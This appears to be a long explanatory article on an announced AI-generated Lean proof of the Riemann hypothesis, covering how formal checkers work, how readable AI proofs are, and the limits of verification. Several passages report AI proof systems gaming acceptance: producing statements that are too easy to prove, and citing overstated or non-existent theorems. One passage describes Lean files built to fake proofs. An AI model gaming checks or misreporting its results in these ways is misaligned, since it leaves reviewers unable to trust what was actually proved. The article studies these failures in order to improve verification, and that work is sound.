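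The proof uses theta functions that come from tori with complex multiplication, such as the torus E in the Hodge example. The derivatives of these functions, suitably scaled, are divisible by very high powers of the inert primes, which are the primes that do not split in the larger number system that belongs to the torus. In the Gaussian integers, for example, 5 splits, but 3, 7 and 11 are inert. For the thousandth derivative and the prime 7, the note's divisibility formula gives 1000/7 + 1000/343 + …, so the derivative contains about 146 factors of 7, less a small correction.

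This gives the proof something like one layer of repetition, and the other layers come from theta lifts. Theta functions belong to a large class of highly symmetrical functions called automorphic forms. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn an automorphic form with one group of symmetries into one with a different group. The proof chains many lifts together, and each one adds more divisibility.

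The proof then repeats Chebyshev's comparison with whole families of automorphic forms in place of a single whole number. The families span spaces of many dimensions, and the proof measures their size as a volume. First it constructs forms that are unusually small for how divisible they are. Shifted copies of these forms fill almost the whole space, which gives an upper limit on the volume. The volume also has a lower limit, for much the same reason that a positive whole number cannot be smaller than 1. Comparing the two limits cancels the enormous main term they share, so nobody has to calculate it, and leaves a limit on the error in a sum over primes.

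The length of the chain matters for the same reason as the amount of repetition in Stepanov's method. The gain from a chain of m lifts grows in proportion to m, but the cost of controlling the denominators grows like m². A toy inequality with the same balance is

m × error ≤ x + m².

When x = 10,000, a chain of either 10 or 1,000 lifts limits the error to 1,010, while a chain of 100 lifts, which is √x, limits it to 200. The real inequality is much messier, but its best chain also has about √x lifts. Alpöge said the choice of this length, which Claude suggested, was the one line that would make other mathematicians fall off their chairs, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

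### Why a limit from above is enough

The proof bounds only the inert primes, and only from above. In the Gaussian integers, the inert primes are those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. We can count them by taking the number of odd primes, subtracting the excess of remainder-1 primes over remainder-3 primes, and halving the result. Below 100 there are 24 odd primes, 11 with remainder 1 and 13 with remainder 3. The excess is −2, so the count is (24 + 2)/2 = 13.

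The zeros of the zeta function affect the first number in this calculation, and the zeros of the L-function affect the second. Because we subtract one number from the other, their waves have opposite signs, and a zero of one function could cancel a zero of the other at the same place. The proof must therefore use a number system in which this doesn't happen.

Suppose that the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. Its wave would rise and fall, with a height that grew like x⁰·⁶, and would eventually exceed any ceiling that grows more slowly, such as x⁰·⁵⁵. A sufficiently low ceiling therefore rules out the zero, and no floor is needed. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, describes how the proof establishes such ceilings on long stretches of numbers, from Y to Y^(3/2). With Y = 10,000, for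 instance, the stretch would run up to a million. There are such stretches as far out as we like, each long enough that the wave would exceed the ceiling somewhere within it. This excludes every zero to the right of the line, and the symmetry between s and 1 − s then excludes those to the left.

### What people have reconstructed

Shortly after the announcement, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). Two weeks later this was still largely right, but mathematicians could say much more precisely which part they didn't understand.

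Mathematicians understand the last stage, from the ceiling on inert primes to the zeros, quite well. It uses classical methods, and *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short version in which an average limit at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on) is enough. But the paper does not derive the main arithmetic bound, so a proof that uses it still relies on the Lean code.

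The difficulty is in that bound. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had a 164-page guide ready the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, both written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide works through the simplest case in full and deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality. It then reduces this inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code contains everything the proof needs, so these statements are not gaps in it, but a reader still has to trust the computer for them.

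The lower limit on the volume seems especially demanding. It draws on Galois representations, Selmer groups and Euler systems, which number theorists developed largely to study elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles used the first two in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted by Kakaes, thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of the Langlands programme, a web of links between automorphic forms and number theory. This reliance on earlier work supports Caraiani's view that the proof is partly a victory for human mathematics. It also means very few people know enough to follow every part.

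It is harder to say what is new in the proof. In March Tao said that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected its proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Using chains of theta lifts to get repeated zeros over the whole numbers looks like such a connection. But Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to judge whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Even sorting the code by subject is difficult, because the automatic classifier that assigns each file on the interactive map to a field of mathematics agrees with a language model's classification only about half the time.

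More readable accounts were appearing every few days. McBurnett lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University and Rubinstein's 45-page outline of Sernau's shorter proof. Claude drafted Adriazola's account, which states exactly which steps it accepts without proof. Naskręcki's atlas divides the argument into 14 components and links 107 of its definitions and theorems to the Lean code. By Rubinstein's count, the original proof depends on nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems, many of them presumably routine.

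On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. The Lean code has rapidly become shorter, which suggests that some of the work may go faster, but it's possible that nobody will know how to explain a shorter proof either.

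## How a computer checks a proof that nobody has read

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, a program called con-leche checked all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The program needs no knowledge of number theory, and it works the same way on theorems small enough to check by hand.

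### From a statement to a verdict

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The theorem's name comes first, then a colon and the statement, and the proof follows the sign `:=`. The proof `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel therefore has to find out whether 2 + 2 and 4 are the same thing once it applies the definitions. In Lean, every natural number is either zero or the successor of another one, and addition has two rules. Adding 0 to n gives n, and adding the successor of m to n gives the successor of n + m. So 2 + 1 is the successor of 2 + 0, which is 3, and 2 + 2 is the successor of 2 + 1, which is 4. Both sides agree, and the kernel accepts the proof. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the same steps would end with 4 on one side and 5 on the other, and the kernel would reject it. (In practice the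 kernel has built-in arithmetic that gets to the answer faster.)

Most theorems need an argument as well as a calculation. The next one is about any two statements p and q. It says that if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p":

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The second line is a term, an expression in Lean's logical language. Lean uses type theory, in which every object has a type. A statement is a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. A proof that one statement implies another is a function that turns any proof of the first into a proof of the second. Here the function takes a proof h of "p and q", splits it into a proof of p and a proof of q, and puts them back together in the opposite order.

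The kernel works out the type of each part. Since h proves "p and q", its right half proves q and its left half proves p. The pair therefore proves "q and p", as the statement requires. If `h.left` came first, the pair would prove "p and q" instead. The kernel would reject the term because the types don't match, even though the theorem is true. The kernel makes the same kind of comparison throughout the Riemann proof.

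People rarely write long proofs as terms. They usually give Lean commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and Lean turns these into a term. Tactics can be large, complicated programs with bugs in them, and AI systems can write new ones. The kernel checks the finished term however Lean produced it, which limits the harm a faulty tactic can do.

*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 = 2, which it first "proves" with the single word `sorry`. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of any proof, so that people can work on the rest of a file first, and treats it as an extra axiom. Lean can list all the axioms a theorem depends on, including those that come in through other theorems, so a `sorry` in any lemma the Riemann proof uses would appear on the list.

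The list for the Riemann proof contains only Lean's three standard axioms, all of which most mathematicians use without noticing. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets us choose a member of any non-empty collection, even if we have no rule for choosing one. The third makes objects equal when we decide to treat them as the same, as we do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

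### Why the statement needs a human reader

The kernel can confirm that a term proves the statement in the file, but people have to decide whether that statement means what mathematicians mean by it. For example, a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether an odd number can be perfect. Suppose someone defines "perfect" in Lean but forgets to exclude the number itself from the sum. Every number n above 1 is divisible by 1 and n, so its divisors add up to at least n + 1, and no number above 1 fits the definition. Lean can then prove in a line or two that no odd number above 1 is perfect. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because the mistake is in the definition. One way to catch the mistake is to try to prove that 6 is perfect, which is impossible under the faulty definition.

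Kevin Buzzard gives an example of the opposite kind in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of his project to teach mathematicians Lean. His deliberately careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and has no valid proof. People therefore tend to notice a mistake that makes a statement false, but they can miss one that makes it too easy to prove. The second kind is more worrying with AI-written Lean, because a system trained to get proofs accepted may learn to produce statements that are easy to prove.

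Readers need to examine only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, not the definitions that appear only inside the proof. If a file in the Riemann proof defined a function wrongly, the kernel would treat it as a different function from the intended one, and would not accept a theorem about one as a theorem about the other. The proof could still use the wrong function, but only if everything it derived from that function was correct.

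For the Riemann hypothesis this takes little time, at least for someone who trusts Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they defined the zeta function and formally stated the hypothesis for the library. Their statement is the usual one, except that it excludes s = 1 as well as the trivial zeros.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how 1 came to be excluded. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives about −0.977 there. Loeffler's first version of the statement did not exclude 1, and the exclusion was added after Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal statement would have been false. Because the value is not 0, the exclusion makes no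 difference, but nobody could have known that from the ordinary definition of the zeta function.

Alpöge's release also includes three statements of its own about Dirichlet L-functions, which bring the total to about twenty lines. One of them is that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 lies on the line. The statement would be false if it allowed a real part of 0. For example, the series 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … equals (1 − 1/2ˢ) × ζ(s), and the first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1. This happens at about 9.06i, which has real part 0.

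Other theorems need far more reading. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, including definitions of most of the sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. This is reasonable evidence, because a wrongly defined sporadic group would probably leave a real one off the list and make the theorem false. However, the proof is less likely to expose a definition that lets in too many groups. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, so anyone formalizing the October proof might have a lot to check before reaching the argument.

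Stating a theorem in Lean can take longer than proving it. In a December discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Buzzard recalled that Lean users had formalized a theorem that Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had set them as a challenge. The eight-page core of the proof took six months. The last ten lines, which connected that core to the theorem Scholze had set, took more than a year, largely because Mathlib lacked the objects in them. Buzzard added that he had always opposed trusting AI to formalize definitions.

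### The kernel, the axioms and the computer

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 somebody announced a Lean-verified disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean and failed once the developers fixed it.

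Mathematicians usually guard against such bugs by checking the proof with other programs. Lean can export a finished proof as plain data, and programmers have written separate checkers for this data in several languages. A false proof would have to pass all of them, which is unlikely if their bugs are different. A random hardware fault is also an implausible explanation when several computers give the same answer.

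A flaw in the logic itself would be harder to detect, because every checker follows the same rules. To address this worry, the mathematician Thomas Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Werner translated ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore produce one in this extended set theory. Mathematicians cannot prove outright that set theory is free of contradictions, but they have relied on it for about a century.

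A small experiment shows which kinds of trick get past the checks. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven tiny Lean files, five of which appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Lean reported a successful build for all seven. The list of axioms exposed two of the tricks, and running the kernel again exposed a third, which had skipped it. Three others passed every automatic check, including one by a separate checker, because they had changed the meaning of something in the statement. Only a person reading the definitions could catch those. (The seventh file was honest.)

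### How mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof

Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof. Eight days later Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the next day Lean's users and developers answered them for that proof in a statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Both the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the statement.

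| Question | What the communities reported |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched its theorem with a separate file that uses only Mathlib. |
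| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it. |

Answering the second question can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He would not comment on the code until he had compiled it, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

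Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks on the Riemann proof. By the evening of 20 November, every file had compiled and passed through Lean's kernel. A checker called nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes. Another, lean4lean, stopped on five files because their calculations exceeded its step limit, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, could not process one construction in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof.

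The communities pointed out that con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. The checks also ran on the exported data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

Sutherland used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run the checks on a proof that also came from Anthropic. This may look circular, but he published the data and the commands, so sceptics can repeat them without any AI. They need a 7.7-gigabyte download and, for the fastest check, a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

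The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis are correct. They did not claim to understand the argument, and said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Their certificate does not mention the generalized version. Sutherland's checks covered that version too, but its statements came from Alpöge's release, so confidence in them depends on the few people who have read them closely.

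The shorter proof by Sernau and colleagues has also passed Sutherland's checks. It uses a different version of Mathlib, and Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that the two versions' definitions are equivalent. An important discrepancy seems unlikely, because the visible statement is the same in both and only some lower-level definitions differ.

### The Lean files in the October release

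OpenAI's October files had a less thorough check. Neal McBurnett downloaded every Lean proof in the release and checked that they were internally consistent. He published his tools and results, and said he had not understood any of the proofs. People can now rely on more than OpenAI's word that the files work, but an internally consistent file can still prove the wrong theorem.

By Buzzard's count, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the main theorem of the corresponding paper. For example, one manuscript claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. The number of main results with a Lean proof is therefore probably somewhat lower than in early counts.

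In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically worked through the four questions for the whole release, though he had no reason to expect failures. Much of the remaining work is comparing each formal statement with the corresponding paper, which is slow and requires people who know both Lean and the subject.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are among the most experienced formalizers, support a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think a badly done effort would probably do lasting damage. For example, later work could build on a faulty definition for years before anyone read that definition.

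### How well people find errors in AI manuscripts

The Hodge proof and many of the other October results have no Lean proof, so experts have to look for mistakes by reading. The best evidence of how hard this is comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have not yet published.

In the first round, in February 2026, AI systems seem to have at least partly solved up to eight of ten problems. They also produced what Daniel Litt called "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", according to *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026). Litt said the models sometimes overstated a result they cited, or buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said the round showed how difficult it can be to check the answers.

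In the second round, which was more systematic, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) had 30 experts referee 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system had written each one. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems to the referees' satisfaction, in one case with an approach that impressed them. But the solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones too briefly.

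One rejected solution addressed whether a randomly changing system could have more than one long-run equilibrium. The solution needed a certain property to hold from every starting point, and it cited a published theorem for this. But the theorem guarantees the property only from almost every starting point, which here can leave out infinitely many. The missing cases were the main difficulty of the problem. The editors wrote that the error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

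Lean would catch this mistake easily. A theorem about almost every starting point has a different type from one about every starting point, so the kernel would reject the step just as it rejects the pair in the wrong order. Lean would also catch the error in another solution from the same round, which cited a non-existent theorem essentially identical to the one it was supposed to prove. In Lean, the author would have to either prove that theorem or add it as an axiom, which would then appear on the list.

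Correct solutions can be hard to check too. One referee found no mathematical errors in a solution but thought its tangled technical arguments made it quite difficult to check line by line. Experts may also disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referee reports into a test of automatic error-finding, keeping only the solutions on which the referees agreed.

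By October the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system in the third round, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the models ProofCouncil uses, solved seven by itself. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that Anthropic's system, Siege, solved three and declined to answer five. The organizers had begun to give wrong answers negative scores, while blank answers scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the penalty reflects the burden of reading an incorrect proof, and warns against combining the results of the second and third rounds because the problems and the scoring both changed.

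These numbers do not give an error rate for OpenAI's October manuscripts, which came from a different model. If anything, First Proof's referees had an easier task, because the people who wrote the problems already had proofs of at most 8 pages in the second round and 12 in the third. Readers of the Hodge manuscript have no such proof to compare it with.

Formalization can also help people find errors in a manuscript. After Alpöge's announcement, about ninety people and their AI coding agents formalized Alessandro Masullo's 940-page rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of these might be misprints, but the group also showed that the whole argument relies on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so it assumes what it is supposed to prove.

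### Can a checked proof still be wrong?

Philosophers can reasonably object that formal proofs do not rule out every error. Tymoczko compared the four colour computation to an experiment, and the same argument applies to Lean. Our confidence in a checked proof depends partly on how a physical machine behaved, and partly on a human judgement that the formal statement means what we think it means, which no kernel can check. It is a further question whether a proof that nobody understands counts as a proof.

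Formalizers accept much of this. Buzzard rejects both the view that any paper with Lean code must be correct and the view that a Lean check means little because the kernel has had bugs. Hales, who says that consistency and reliability are what matter to him in mathematics, defends formal proof as an exhaustive check down to the basic rules of logic. Their case does not require the check to be infallible, because any error in a formal proof has to be in the statement, the axioms or a few fairly small programs, all of which many people can examine repeatedly, rather than on any page as in an ordinary proof.

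Experience so far mostly supports the formalizers. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture lasted only a few days, whereas the faulty proof of the unbalanced group theorem stood for forty years. The comparison is a little unfair, because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts immediate scrutiny, unlike a technical theorem about groups. A wrong definition in an obscure Lean file could probably go unnoticed for a long time too.

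## Why AI proofs are hard to read and how they are made readable

Some AI proofs are easy to read. In spring 2026 Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a 60-year-old Erdős problem. The model's proof was less than a page long, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book with the most elegant proof of every theorem.

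Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that AI solutions are often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated" and needlessly complicated, even when they contain important new ideas. Cohn adds that human work often goes through a similar stage, but that people try hard not to leave it in that state.

### What makes a proof hard to follow

The Riemann proof is extremely long, but AI proofs of easy theorems tend to be long too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what came earlier in the book. Euclid's proofs average 314 words in English translation. GPT-6 Astra's average 375 words, Claude Opus 4.6's 568 and Claude Fable 5.1's 702. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting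 points, compared with 13% of Euclid's.

Suppose a proof needs the fact that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, which is Euclid's fifth proposition. Euclid would cite that proposition. A proof that derives the fact from congruent triangles is equally valid, but the reader has to work through it and may not notice that it repeats a familiar theorem. The citations probably differ partly because the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid often uses a definition without citing it. But even when the models cited other theorems, they tended to choose more distant ones.

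Missing motivation can also make a short proof hard to read. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, says that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the most interesting ones. It also tends to omit how a result relates to earlier work and the overview that would help a reader decide whether to continue. People leave things out too. According to *From Solvers to Research*, Gowers has pointed out that finished proofs commonly omit the moves that led to their discovery. But a specialist reading a colleague's paper can often guess those moves because both learned the subject in the same way.

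Some proofs contain detours that nobody removed. Landymore reports that Alpöge wrote of the Riemann proof, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured something similar in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects. An intermediate claim normally makes a proof shorter, because we prove it once and then cite it wherever we need it. Aryal compared the size of each proof with its size when every such citation is replaced by the claim's full argument. The replacement made 40% of OpenAI's proofs smaller, so the intermediate claims in those proofs had added more length than they saved. In Mathlib the figure was 13%.

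OpenAI's proofs also contained more repetition than those in Mathlib. If a proof goes through the same ten-line calculation five times, proving it once and citing it each time would save about 35 lines. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible savings of this kind, compared with 73% in Mathlib. These figures measure size, and a separately stated claim that saves no space may still help a reader by marking a milestone. But repetition also makes work for readers, who have to recognize that slightly different passages contain the same calculation.

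Other steps come from Lean tactics that search through combinations of known rules until one works. Aryal found that these tactics explain most of the extra length of OpenAI's proofs, which call them more often than Mathlib's proofs do. A step found this way is correct, but the only reason for it may be that the program tried it and it worked.

A search makes a proof less difficult to read when the reader knows what the search was for. In November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, even with no outside force on the fluid. The proof first builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an exact one exists nearby. Readers do not need a reason for each digit of the approximation. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized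 Riemann Hypothesis*, considers the general strategy broadly clear, although the paper still needs a proper write-up.

Proofs also introduce new objects without an explanation of why they are useful. The factor 1 + xy in the Jacobian counterexample was unexplained until Tao showed where it came from. Finding the right name or definition can take longer than simplifying a formula. Alpöge thinks the main lesson of his proof is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. McBurnett quotes him as saying that any real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

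When a human proof is unclear, readers can ask its author. In September Alpöge and Buckmaster announced results about fluids, after spending weeks reworking arguments that had come partly from AI. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas over the phone to Tao (2026), who called this "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. Tao also expected that the Riemann proof would take time to digest, but that having a human author to talk to would help. For most of OpenAI's October results, readers had no author to ask, and they could not question the model because it was unreleased.

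### Why a formal proof hides its ideas

A proof in Lean makes most of these problems worse, even when the theorem is simple. Let S(n) be the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The formula 2 × S(n) = n(n + 1) has a two-line proof:

> Suppose the formula holds for n. Adding the next number, n + 1, to the sum adds 2(n + 1) to the left side. Since n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2), the formula also holds for n + 1.

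It clearly holds for 0, so it holds for 1, then for 2, and so on. Here is the same argument with the steps written out:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 2 × S(0) = 0 × (0 + 1) | both sides are 0 |
| 2 × S(n) = n(n + 1) | assumption |
| 2 × S(n + 1) = 2 × ((n + 1) + S(n)) | definition of S |
| = 2(n + 1) + 2 × S(n) | multiply out |
| = 2(n + 1) + n(n + 1) | use the assumption |
| = (2 + n)(n + 1) | take out the common factor |
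| = (n + 2)(n + 1) | change the order of addition |
| = (n + 1)(n + 2) | change the order of multiplication |

*Lean*, a presentation on Leonardo de Moura's website, gives a Lean version of this proof that names a rule for each of the last five rows. The argument depends on the row that uses the assumption. The other four are algebra that most readers do without noticing, so someone writing for people would leave them out, and the omission would show readers which row matters. Lean needs all five, its kernel checks them in the same way, and nothing in the code marks the important one.

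The full proof that the kernel checks is longer still. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) explains that Lean adds its own details, such as which kind of number a plus sign applies to, and that these appear next to the theorems the mathematician chose to use. The important row is easy to find among eight, but much harder to find among the hundreds of thousands of theorems in the original Riemann code.

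Even the two-line version leaves something out, because we have to know the formula before we can prove it this way. Another proof shows where the formula comes from. Write the sum forwards, and write it backwards underneath:

```
1 +   2   +   3   + … + n
n + (n−1) + (n−2) + … + 1
```

Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two sums together make n(n + 1). The same idea works for any evenly spaced list. For 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, the four columns each add up to 18, which makes 72, so the sum is half of that, or 36. Shortening and relabeling the table of steps would never produce this proof, because the table doesn't contain the idea of pairing numbers.

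### First proofs and right proofs

In his essay, based on his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao asks what mathematicians want when they solve problems. He starts with the obvious goal of solving as many as possible. That would reward wrong solutions, so he adds that somebody must verify them. But a verified proof may be unreadable, so it also needs a clear explanation. Other mathematicians then have to accept and use the result, and finally it has to become part of the standard theory of the subject.

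Tao calls the first stage proof generation and the later work proof digestion. Digestion consists of exposition, refereeing, publication and what he calls canonicalization, which means giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", stating it in its natural generality and connecting it to related results. For the sum formula, the pairing argument is a good candidate for the right proof, because it works for every evenly spaced list and is easy to remember.

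He expects AI to speed up generation and verification more than the later stages, so that correct proofs pile up faster than people can explain or absorb them. He describes this as a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and doubts that journals and prizes designed for scarcity will work well under abundance. Canonicalization is the slowest stage and, in his view, the most valuable. Today's AI systems depend on it because they learned mathematics from the textbooks and theories it produced.

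Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof incomplete if no person can properly explain it, even if Lean has accepted it and the theorem is not in doubt. By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct but incomplete, because nobody has fully understood it yet.

Tao also warns that a text can be too polished. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down. If an AI system removes these signs, the paper may be easy to read but hard to learn from. He draws partly on his own experience with Jean Bourgain's papers, which frustrated him when he was young but eventually taught him how Bourgain thought. Other readers may have given up on those papers. An account of an AI system's failed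 attempts could restore some of the lost information, but OpenAI published very few such accounts with its October results.

### Making a Lean proof shorter

Work on a large Lean proof can start with a map of its dependencies. *TheoremGraph* (2026) presents LeanGraph, a program that reads a compiled project, makes a point for each theorem or definition that a person might want to look at, and connects each point to the ones it uses. For 25 projects, including Mathlib, this produced 388,105 points and about 11.3 million connections.

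Nobody can read a map of that size, so other tools select from it. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes one called Lean Compass, which starts from the main theorem and keeps only the parts of the project that could affect its meaning. It leaves out Mathlib, which it treats as trusted. This helps with checking a statement, but someone who wants the idea of the proof needs a different selection. With Lean Blueprint, people make that selection themselves by writing an ordinary explanation and linking its statements to the matching Lean code, as *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) explains.

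A map also shows which parts of a proof are unused. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of the Riemann proof that volunteers had reorganized. Deleting the unused parts would have removed only 2.8% of the lines occupied by theorems and definitions, less than Alpöge's remark might suggest. The five main theorems depended, directly or indirectly, on 94.8% of the version's 871,784 theorems and definitions.

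This somewhat understates how much deletion could shorten the original, because the volunteers had already removed some apparently unused parts and the researchers did not look for needless steps inside a theorem. But it suggests that the proof contains few unused steps and many roundabout ones. Similarly, the proof in the first section that checks 25 products of last digits needs all 25, so nothing can be deleted, although the rectangle of dots proves the same result without them.

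The big reduction in length came from rewriting the proof. The Lean community adopted a condensed version based on the work of Sernau and colleagues, which has about 480,000 lines, including comments and blank lines, and 26,018 theorems and definitions on the map. Takamatsu and colleagues could match only 47 of these to the volunteers' version by name or wording. Nine of the 47 were the main theorems and the definitions in their statements, which had to stay the same. The new version is shorter because it has far fewer theorems and definitions; their average length is still about 13.5 lines.

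Text matching can miss a lemma that has been reworded, so this doesn't show that the rewriters found new ideas. But it does mean that someone who has studied the original code can't simply apply their notes to the new version. The people who made the shorter proof say that it has passed only machine checks and that no mathematician has read it through.

AI systems can also learn to shorten proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) presents the first language model trained to simplify Lean proofs. The model learns from its own attempts, without human examples, and shortens a proof repeatedly. Lean can check each new version, so a simplification that breaks the proof can be rejected. On average, the system shortened proofs by 87% on MiniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench, two collections of competition-style problems. It shortened an AI system's proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by 49%.

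A shorter proof can be harder to follow. One short command can call a tactic whose search produces several pages of hidden steps, which Aryal measured. Replacing ten readable lines with that command would improve the score but make the proof worse for a reader.

It is also unclear whether people must understand a proof before it can be made much simpler. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), which contains a long proof produced with AI, predicts that human understanding will come first and lead to a much shorter version, with AI testing each proposed shortcut. The Riemann rewrite is evidence against this, at least for the early stages, because it made the proof far shorter before anyone had understood it. According to de Moura's presentation, the team that formalized Peter Scholze's challenge theorem had earlier simplified the proof without fully understanding it,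 using Lean as a guide and without today's AI.

### Turning Lean into prose

The next task is to write a version that people can read. Axiom's system AxiomProver was given a theorem about prime numbers in ordinary language and proved it entirely in Lean. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) describes how the mathematicians turned that proof into a paper. They had to study the code, work out the ideas behind it and present them in a sensible order, leaving out the routine details that Lean requires. At first glance, the published argument doesn't look like the Lean proof.

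Simplifying the code first can help. In January 2026 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a result known as Erdős problem 728 in Lean. Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle on that proof to simplify it. The readable account, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), follows the simplified version.

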